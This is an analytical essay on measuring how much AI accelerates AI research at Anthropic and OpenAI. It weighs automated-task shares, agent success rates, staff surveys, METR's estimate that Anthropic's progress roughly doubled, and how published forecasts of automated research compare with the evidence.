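### Research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a kind of work when it carries out that work under human supervision. The figure appears to come from the 378 categories of task that Tadepalli describes, and it is the closest any laboratory has come to publishing the share of its research that is automated.

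Suppose that the 26% is right, that this work now takes people no time, and that AI gives no help with anything else. The uplift on the old mix of work would then be 1/0.74, or about 1.35. If people can move their effort to other tasks, Tadepalli's formula with his elasticity of 0.61 gives an uplift of up to about 2.2. The index also leaves out work that people still lead while AI does much of it, which was probably the larger source of gains in mid-2026. The true uplift could therefore be well above 1.35 even if the index is accurate.

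Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Claude may rate its own work too highly, and a newer Claude model may apply a different standard than the model that rated the February work, so part of the rise could come from how the work was rated. If Anthropic weights each category by the hours staff spend on it now, a category loses weight as Claude takes it over, and the index understates the automated share. Fixing the weights at pre-AI hours would avoid this problem.

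thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. A straight line through the February and August figures would reach 100% around the start of 2028. Both projections assume that the last categories of work will be no harder to hand over than the first. According to Anthropic's June account, Claude's largest remaining weakness was in choosing goals, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

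It also gives some evidence that this weakness is shrinking. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic chose moments where people had gone wrong, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The 13-point improvement is better evidence of progress, although it again relies on Claude as the judge.

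### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI has measured its agents' work on real tasks from its researchers. It published two reports titled *Research acceleration* in 2026. In the first, subtitled *The view inside OpenAI* and published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months.

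OpenAI's later report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), counts tasks that agents finish on their own. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates by phase of research from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building infrastructure.

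Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI cautions that changes in these choices may explain part of the rise in the success rate. For example, if agents always succeeded at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, an increase in the share of easy tasks from 26% to 72% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The success rate would instead understate the improvement if researchers save their hardest tasks for the newest models, and OpenAI found in its September report that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level work over time.

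A success rate also doesn't measure speedup. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent failed. The time she saves depends on how long she takes to write the instructions and check the result.

| Agent's success rate | Task speedup with 15 minutes of instructing and checking | With 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (two-to-four-hour tasks, March) | 1.17 | 0.91 |
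| 25% (code for serving models) | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 46% (two-to-four-hour tasks, October) | 1.60 | 1.15 |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 3.4 | 1.8 |

With an hour of checking, March's agents would have slowed her down, while October's would have made her 15% faster. The calculation leaves out that OpenAI's researchers increasingly run several agents at once, so a failed attempt may waste little of their time.

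Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses these data to argue against forecasts based on METR's time horizon. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. Months later, OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The models come from different companies and the two tests define success differently, but the gap probably also reflects how much easier it is to specify test tasks than real research.

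Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. That rate depends heavily on the definition of success, and here a Claude judge decided whether the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing correction. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and the other company by how long they would take a person, so 76% and 46% don't show which company's agents are better. Both companies' rates rose quickly, though.

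### What agents cost and what they are worth

OpenAI also publishes how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Agent time had first exceeded human time in June. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62% in a month, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day.

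These figures measure inputs to research. An agent that retries a failing program all night adds as much to the total running time as one that works all night and solves the problem. The figures do show that a company short of chips considers agents worth a large and growing share of them. They also show that researchers use agents very unevenly, which supports the suspicion that average gains hide small gains for many people.

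Some of the September data are relevant to whether compute is a bottleneck. OpenAI found that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, but noted that its available compute had also grown a great deal. In August it restricted work on its most capable model for security reasons, and that model's share of the chips used for one kind of training fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity within the week. Researchers evidently had more experiments waiting than they had the chips to run, as one would expect if compute limits progress more than labour does.

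OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, which is an indirect measure of the agents' value. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, reports 101 respondents.

If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, the agents multiply the team's effective headcount by about 1.67. Greenblatt's rule gives headcount an exponent of 0.55 and compute an exponent of 0.45, so the answer about headcount implies a progress speedup of at most about 1.32, and the answer about compute implies about 1.17. Someone who believed that agents made the team 12 times as productive should have been willing to give up more than 90% of its members to keep the agents.

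The question was hypothetical, three months is too short for some losses to show, and respondents may have assumed they could keep older agents. Still, they had to weigh agents against other things they value, which they don't have to do when asked for a productivity percentage.

OpenAI also asked its researchers who had the main ideas behind its recent models. They credited people with nearly all of them, though some who worked on the early stages of training GPT-6.2 Astra had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial...* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer assisted by a 2024 model. So most researchers at OpenAI would rather have agents than an extra colleague, but still see them as helping to carry out human ideas.

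### What staff say they gain

Anthropic has surveyed its staff about their productivity and published some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany its models. METR notes that the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible.

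Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises the lack of public information about what the fourfold figure meant and how carefully Anthropic had run the survey. But it describes surveys of employees, managers and leaders as one of the best current ways to assess such gains, especially for models the public can't use. METR was more critical of the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It thought the survey gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at estimating their own gains.

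METR ran a larger survey between February and April 2026, with 349 technical workers at many organisations. It asked separately about AI's effect on the value of their work and on their speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would take without AI. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording of the question. With one wording, respondents put their gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027.

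METR doubts that even the value figures are accurate. Only about 2% of the people it contacted by email replied, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been better calibrated or overcorrected.

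The highest figures come from informal polls on Slack at Anthropic. Staff who used its most capable internal model in October 2026 reported being about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), its reasons were that people had answered with little effort and that a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

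### Why people overrate their gains

The developers in METR's 2025 trial felt faster with AI but were slower, and some of the lost time is easy to overlook. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant described turning to social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it finished.

The question can also inflate the answer, even when people judge time correctly. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff report their uplift on new tasks, which is higher than their uplift in value. Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks she does 45 times as fast with AI, and gets no help with the other 30 hours. Without AI, those tasks would take 450 hours and the whole week's work 480, so she can truthfully report a 12-fold speedup.

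But if the value of research is a weighted product, with a weight of a quarter on the work that AI does, her output is worth only 45^0.25, or about 2.6, times as much as before. On Greenblatt's rule, that gives a progress speedup of about 1.7. A company could therefore average 12 in a poll and still progress less than twice as fast as before, even if the respondents' perceptions are accurate.

The same model shows why the doubling between the two polls is hard to interpret. A reported gain of 6 corresponds to a speedup of 21 on those 10 hours and a value of about 2.1. When the reported gain doubles to 12, the value rises by only about a fifth. The error in people's reports grows as AI gets faster at low-value tasks, so we can't assume that the change between polls is more reliable than the levels.

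METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity instead of the researchers. A manager can compare what a team delivered this quarter with what it delivered a year ago, although a manager at an AI company may want the company's product to look useful.

The table lists the main measures. None captures progress speedup directly, because code, finished tasks and staff opinions all concern the work that goes into a model, not how much the model improves.

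| Measure | Latest value | Who measured it | Quantity it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | over 80% (May 2026) | Anthropic | Researcher uplift, very loosely |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level (second quarter of 2026) | Anthropic | Researcher uplift, after discounts for quality |
| Uplift derived from code volume | about 2.5 | Kwa, from Anthropic's data | Researcher uplift, from coding alone |
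| Share of AI research that Claude leads | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | Researcher uplift, through the automated share |
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 46% (October 2026) | OpenAI | Task speedup, if checking time is known |
| What staff would give up to keep agents | 30% of compute or 40% of headcount | OpenAI | Researcher uplift, and indirectly progress speedup |
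| Gain in speed among technical workers | 3 (February to April 2026) | METR | Task speedup, on the tasks people now choose |
| Gain in value among technical workers | 1.4 to 2 (February to April 2026) | METR | Researcher uplift |
| Poll of 130 Anthropic research staff | about 4 (March 2026) | Anthropic | Researcher uplift, probably too high |
| Informal Slack polls at Anthropic | about 12 (October 2026) | Anthropic staff, reported by METR | Task speedup more than researcher uplift |

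## Has AI progress itself become faster?

One way to measure how quickly models improve is to give a company's successive models the same tests and see how fast the scores rise. The scores depend only on work that reaches a finished model, so they won't rise faster if AI speeds up a researcher's work but she loses the gain while her jobs wait for chips, or spends it on experiments that lead nowhere.

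Scores are weak evidence of what caused faster progress, however, because new staff or more chips can also speed it up. Isolating the effect of AI would require comparing the company's progress with how fast it would have moved in the same months without AI, and no company has run an experiment to find out. The pace of progress is therefore the most direct measure of progress speedup but also the hardest to attribute to AI.

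### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure this pace from inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

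thezvi quotes METR's summary of what it saw. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for internal models, the computing power used in each area of training, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, and records of which staff had contributed which advances. METR also held about 15 interviews, whose agreed scope left out the most sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic declined to provide information. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR did not try the unreleased models itself, so its estimate depends on scores that Anthropic supplied.

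METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that explaining what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show other laboratories how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

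thezvi takes METR to be implying that its unpublished case is stronger than its published one. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, in its own words, "much more than would be ideal".

### A steeper line

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x. They based this judgement on all the evidence, including the redacted part. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

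METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models gained about as much on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

The estimate relies heavily on models the public has never used. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR could place such models on the same timeline as released ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to them.

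thezvi concedes that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept improving at its old pace. After a single jump, later models should stay a fixed distance above the old trend, whereas with a faster pace that distance should keep growing. METR found a lasting change more plausible after seeing the newer models, but three models trained within a few months provide little evidence for distinguishing the two.

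The confidence interval is also narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, and that other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

The assumption matters because an index has to convert test results into an amount of ability. Suppose one model solves half the tasks in a test and its successor solves three quarters. That gain could reflect a small improvement in ability if the newly solved tasks were only slightly harder than the old ones, or a large improvement if they were much harder. At 1.1, the low end of the range, Anthropic's progress would hardly have accelerated.

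### The slow years before

Measured acceleration can be high because recent progress is fast or because earlier progress was slow. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

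The estimated speedup depends on the starting rate. Suppose Anthropic's index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the true earlier rate had been 13.5 points a year, the ratio would be only 1.4, even with the same later rate. METR lists an unusually low growth rate from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

AI progress across the industry had also sped up before October 2025. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, compared several trends on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, two separate lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed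 no acceleration. Epoch AI warns that other curves also fit the individual measures well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in December 2024, in the middle of METR's baseline period. Some of Anthropic's later rise could therefore be due to Anthropic catching up with a change that had already reached its competitors. That would help explain why the ratio is lower when METR includes every developer.

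Industry-wide figures can mislead in the other direction, by exaggerating acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. Growth in the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it rose. An index that tracks the best model from any company can speed up in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

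### Tests that a computer can grade

METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, describe these as tasks that a program or a language model can grade, unlike "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. If Anthropic's models improved twice as fast on well-specified tasks but no faster on messy ones, AECI would still show a doubling in the rate of progress.

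*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) makes the same objection to METR's time horizon and adds a statistical one. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks, twice the length the previous leader had managed two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few left that could show its limit. Lee concluded in April 2026 that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

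An index that combines many benchmarks is less affected by the limits of any one test, but it is still weighted toward tasks that are easy to grade. Naam's comparison of test results with the tasks OpenAI's researchers actually delegate suggests a large gap between them. METR also has reason to suspect an error in the opposite direction, since AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in what models achieved in practice.

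Progress on gradable tasks still matters for whether AI can speed up its own development, because much of the work of making models more efficient is gradable. A doubling on AECI is weaker evidence about the choice of research directions, which people still control.

### How much of it comes from AI

METR wrote that a marked acceleration would be surprising in itself. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends on ever larger training runs, so other inputs would have to grow very fast to change the overall pace. METR then had to work out which inputs had grown.

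It was confident that training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's training runs had been getting larger throughout, so the earlier rate of progress already reflected that growth. Compute could have made the line steeper only by growing faster than before, and METR, which had Anthropic's figures, found that it had not.

Progress may instead have sped up because companies shifted compute towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. A company can multiply a small budget for this training very quickly, but not for long. The essay *METR Time Horizons* observes that time horizons were growing about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. Anthropic gave METR compute figures for each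 area of training, which allowed METR to look for such a shift. METR's estimate for Anthropic up to October 2026 shows no return to the old pace yet.

More staff could also explain part of the change. Brinsa reports that one person told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another researcher told of colleagues who used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but who now tried far more ideas with AI. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup was due to AI.

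METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Most of the rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge came after 2025, which supports this view. If AI were the main cause from the start, progress should have quickened gradually as its use spread. A sudden change in October 2025 would fit hiring or a new training method better. A single rate for the whole year after October cannot distinguish a gradual change from a sudden one, though METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

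Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. They described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of training, but McCandlish, summarizing METR's findings, says AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop further progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, new algorithms, or chips for experiments or training. It saw no evidence of a significant one, and concluded that there was a significant risk of still faster acceleration. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot judge how close any of these limits is.

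Researchers could read today's data correctly and still miss a compute bottleneck, because a shortage of compute has little visible effect until labour has grown much more than compute.

### What Anthropic had published before

Anthropic had been reporting on its own acceleration all year, and METR had found those reports hard to rely on. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that a catastrophe from its models automating research was very unlikely. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It would probably have disagreed without its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a major field. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one, and it asked for indicators that would give earlier warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds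 that the February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

By the time Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026, its models scored too high on its best task-based tests for the tests to tell a good model from a better one (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. It wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

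METR read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless at this level of precision, but a reader who learns only that the factor is below 2 might reasonably imagine 1.3.

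METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

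According to thezvi, the system cards for two later models reported figures of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Document | Estimate of the acceleration |
|---|---|
| Public risk report, August 2026 | Significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| Private risk report, August 2026 | Just below 2 |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
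| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, November 2026 | About 2 (1.3 to 3), and 1.9 on AECI |

The increase across the last three figures may reflect better data on a change that had already happened, rather than an acceleration that grew within weeks. Infobae reports that METR explained its estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included newer, unreleased models. The private estimate from August was close to METR's, which supports this reading.

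McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its safety policy. Outsiders could learn most from the scores and dates of the individual models behind the 1.9 figure, which would let them test the slow baseline and the single jump.

### What a doubling implies

If METR is right, progress is twice as fast as before. The simplest calculation assumes that progress is proportional to researchers' output, which gives an uplift of 2. By Amdahl's law, AI then saves half of the old working time.

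That calculation leaves out compute. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight and an elasticity of 1, progress speeds up by the square root of the uplift, so doubling the rate of progress requires a fourfold uplift. Anthropic's survey produced a fourfold figure in the spring, but Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the company had reached a serial uplift that large.

METR's figures allow a lower estimate. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8, which requires an uplift of about 3.2. At that uplift, work that used to take 100 hours takes about 31.

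However, larger training runs also contribute to progress, and METR found that their growth had not sped up. Suppose training runs and research each supplied half of the earlier progress. For the total to rise from 1 to 1.8 while training runs' contribution stays at 0.5, research's contribution has to rise from 0.5 to 1.3, a factor of 2.6. The uplift then has to be the square of 2.6, or about 6.8. The table repeats the calculation for other values of the overall pace, with AI always causing 80% of the increase.

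| Pace compared with before | Part due to AI | Uplift needed if all progress comes from research | Uplift needed if half came from larger training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 18 |

These uplifts are relative to the period before October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI, so their total uplift would be slightly larger. Kwa estimated an uplift of about 2.5 from coding help alone in the second quarter of 2026. Under the square-root rule, that would make progress about 1.6 times as fast, or about 1.3 times if half of progress comes from larger training runs. Models improved between then and October, and AI helps with more than code, so an uplift of 3 is easy to believe. An uplift near 7 is harder to reconcile with Kwa's figure. The true acceleration may therefore be closer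 to 1.4 than to 2, unless research responds more strongly to extra labour than the square-root rule assumes.

A real doubling would also be evidence about how tightly compute limits research. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, research can speed up by a factor of at most 2. If half of the earlier progress came from larger training runs, AI could then raise the overall pace by a factor of at most 1.5, below the 1.8 that METR's estimates imply. An overall pace of 1.4 would fit that elasticity, with an uplift of about 4.6. Whether Anthropic has already shown that compute is not a tight limit therefore depends on which of METR's estimates is closer to the truth.

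Even an exact figure for the uplift would not settle what comes next. Both imaginary laboratories reach an uplift of 3.2, but A's uplift jumps to 100 about eighteen months later, while B's, which reaches 3.2 soon after year 4, continues to rise gradually.

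## Which observations would tell gradual from abrupt acceleration?

If a small speedup today is compatible with a large one later, what evidence would count against the large one? Someone who expects an abrupt acceleration can explain away each disappointing measurement by saying that AI hasn't yet taken over enough of the work. Toner and colleagues found that both sides can explain away evidence like this. If people who expect slow progress point out that models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect fast progress can reply that the models only lack good software tools. If the fast side points to the growing share of tasks that AI can do, the slow side can reply that those tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so getting through them quickly only means that AI will reach the hard ones sooner. Toner and colleagues concluded that evidence would be unlikely to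 settle the disagreement in advance.

This objection holds for a forecast that gives neither a date nor any values to expect before it, but it is weaker against the several forecasters who have published both.

### Forecasts with numbers attached

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* lists the speedups to AI research predicted in the *AI 2027* forecast. AI was estimated to speed up research by a factor of 1.03 to 1.3 when the forecast was published in 2025. The predicted factor was 5 once an AI could do all the coding of a company's best engineer, 25 for an AI better than the best human researcher, 250 for one vastly better than that, and 2,000 for one much better than people at every mental task.

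So far, only the lowest figure has been tested against much evidence. METR's 2025 trial found a slowdown among outside developers, and Anthropic's heaviest users of Claude Code reported a median gain of 1.25 that September. AI Futures Project, which made the forecast, has since lowered its estimate of the factor for 2025. None of this is evidence for or against an abrupt acceleration, because a sceptic would also have predicted a figure near 1.

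The factor of 5 is a bolder prediction because the forecast also describes the system. With that system, a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. If a laboratory had such a system and its research went only 1.5 times as fast as before, the forecast's account of acceleration would be wrong, regardless of when the system arrived. If its research went 5 times as fast, compute could not be capping the speedup at 2, as it does in the example with an elasticity of 0.5.

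In August 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario and estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. AI's effect on research was further behind than most of the other measures.

Anthropic had made an even bolder prediction in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected AI matching Nobel laureates in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research complained that the company had given few intermediate predictions, so he worked out what they would have to be. He shortened the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of its length, which gives the speedups for research engineers in the table.

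| Date | Speedup on the fast timeline | Nearest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 | 1.25, from Anthropic's heaviest Claude Code users |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | 1.6 in April, from Greenblatt |
| June 2026 | almost 3 | 2 in August, from AI Futures Project; about 2.5, from Kwa |
| September 2026 | about 5 | about 3, inferred from METR's estimate of progress |

The estimates measure slightly different things, and the last depends on the rule that progress grows as the square root of uplift. Still, the gap has widened at almost every step. The fast timeline also had AI able, by September 2026, to complete most engineering tasks that take people many months, but in October OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks. The timeline then had AI fully automating research engineering in December 2026 and all AI research in February 2027. Greenblatt gave the prediction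 about a 6% chance and said it would be clearly false if AI obviously could not do these things by July 2027.

He forecast that AI might make research engineers about twice as fast by early 2027. Briefly, an aggregator, quotes him in *My picture of the present in AI* as putting the speedup at 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 by April. If the summer estimates of 2 or more are right, the speedup has come somewhat earlier than he forecast. In April 2026 he raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. A METR researcher who writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) made predictions about AI's software skills in mid-January 2026 and found them much too conservative a month later.

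The fastest forecast of researcher uplift was too high, while some cautious forecasts of capability were too low. The forecasters changed their minds when this happened, which people with an unfalsifiable view would have no reason to do. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists a piece by Greenblatt whose title gives one condition for changing his mind. He would "radically shorten" his timelines if Anthropic's Mythos model had really made staff four times as productive.

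In August 2026, AI Futures Project's lead estimate was that AI made coding at the leading companies twice as fast, an uplift of 2, and that the uplift's excess over 1 doubles every five months. On this trend, the uplift would be 3 in January 2027, 5 in June, 9 in November, and 20 around May 2028. AI Futures Project expects that at an uplift of about 20, the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. An uplift still near 2 in the summer of 2027 would refute the trend.

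The evidence for the five-month doubling time is thin. The multiplier reported by Anthropic's staff rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date, and then to five out of respect for other researchers' opinions. But the 1.25 is a median among 30 heavy users, and AI Futures Project treats the 4 as a geometric mean from a different survey, so the two don't form a series. Greenblatt's move from 1.4 to 1.6 in about three months does imply a doubling time of five months, but he is one of the researchers whose opinions AI Futures Project took into account, so his estimate isn't independent evidence.

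### Why a series tells more than one reading

Suppose two laboratories both start with people doing 80% of the work and AI doing the rest instantly. The human share halves each year in one laboratory and falls by 20 percentage points a year in the other.

| Year | Human share halves | Speedup | Ratio to year before | Human share falls by 20 points | Speedup | Ratio to year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
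| 0 | 80% | 1.25 | | 80% | 1.25 | |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 | 2 | 60% | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 20% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 10% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 5% | 20 | 2 | 0% | no limit | no limit |

The laboratory that accelerates gradually has the larger speedup for the first three years, so a large speedup is not evidence of abrupt acceleration. A single measured speedup of 2.5 could come from either laboratory. The ratio between successive measurements distinguishes them, because it stays at 2 in the gradual case and keeps rising in the abrupt one.

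Ratios also cancel any error that multiplies every reading by the same amount. If staff always overestimate their speedup by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, every reading is too high but the ratios are correct. The ratios will be wrong if the error changes, and people probably exaggerate more as AI gets faster at tasks of little value.

When the speedup is small, the ratio of each year's speedup to the previous year's can rise even if acceleration is gradual. For example, if we start the smooth trend that AI Futures Project describes at 1.25 and let the excess over 1 double each year, the speedups are 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5, and the ratios are 1.2, 1.33, 1.5 and 1.67. These ratios rise because the speedup started close to 1, but they level off just below 2, whereas in the abrupt case they keep rising.

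Whether acceleration is gradual or abrupt depends on how automation ends. If AI does its share of the work instantly, the speedup's excess over 1 equals the automated share divided by the human share. For this excess to keep doubling at a constant rate forever, the automated share must approach 100% without reaching it. In its full model, AI Futures Project instead assumes that the share reaches 100%, because AI should eventually be able to do every coding task, so the doubling time shortens.

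Noise makes the pattern harder to see. Suppose each yearly reading has a standard error of 10%. In the laboratory where the human share falls by 20 points a year, the ratio between successive readings rises from 1.33 to 1.5 by the third reading, but that rise is only about half the standard error of the comparison. By the fourth reading, when the speedup is 5 and full automation is a year away, the departure from a constant ratio is about two standard errors. Quarterly readings would give an earlier warning if their errors were independent.

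Existing measurements are much noisier than this. Anthropic's polls gave 4 in March 2026, then 6 and 12 by October. The ratio between successive results rose, which would suggest an abrupt acceleration if the polls were comparable, but they used different questions and groups of staff. Answers to METR's survey of technical workers imply that the gain in value grew by 54% in the year to March 2026 and would grow by 25% in the next. This suggests that growth is slowing, but it relies on the workers' memories and expectations.

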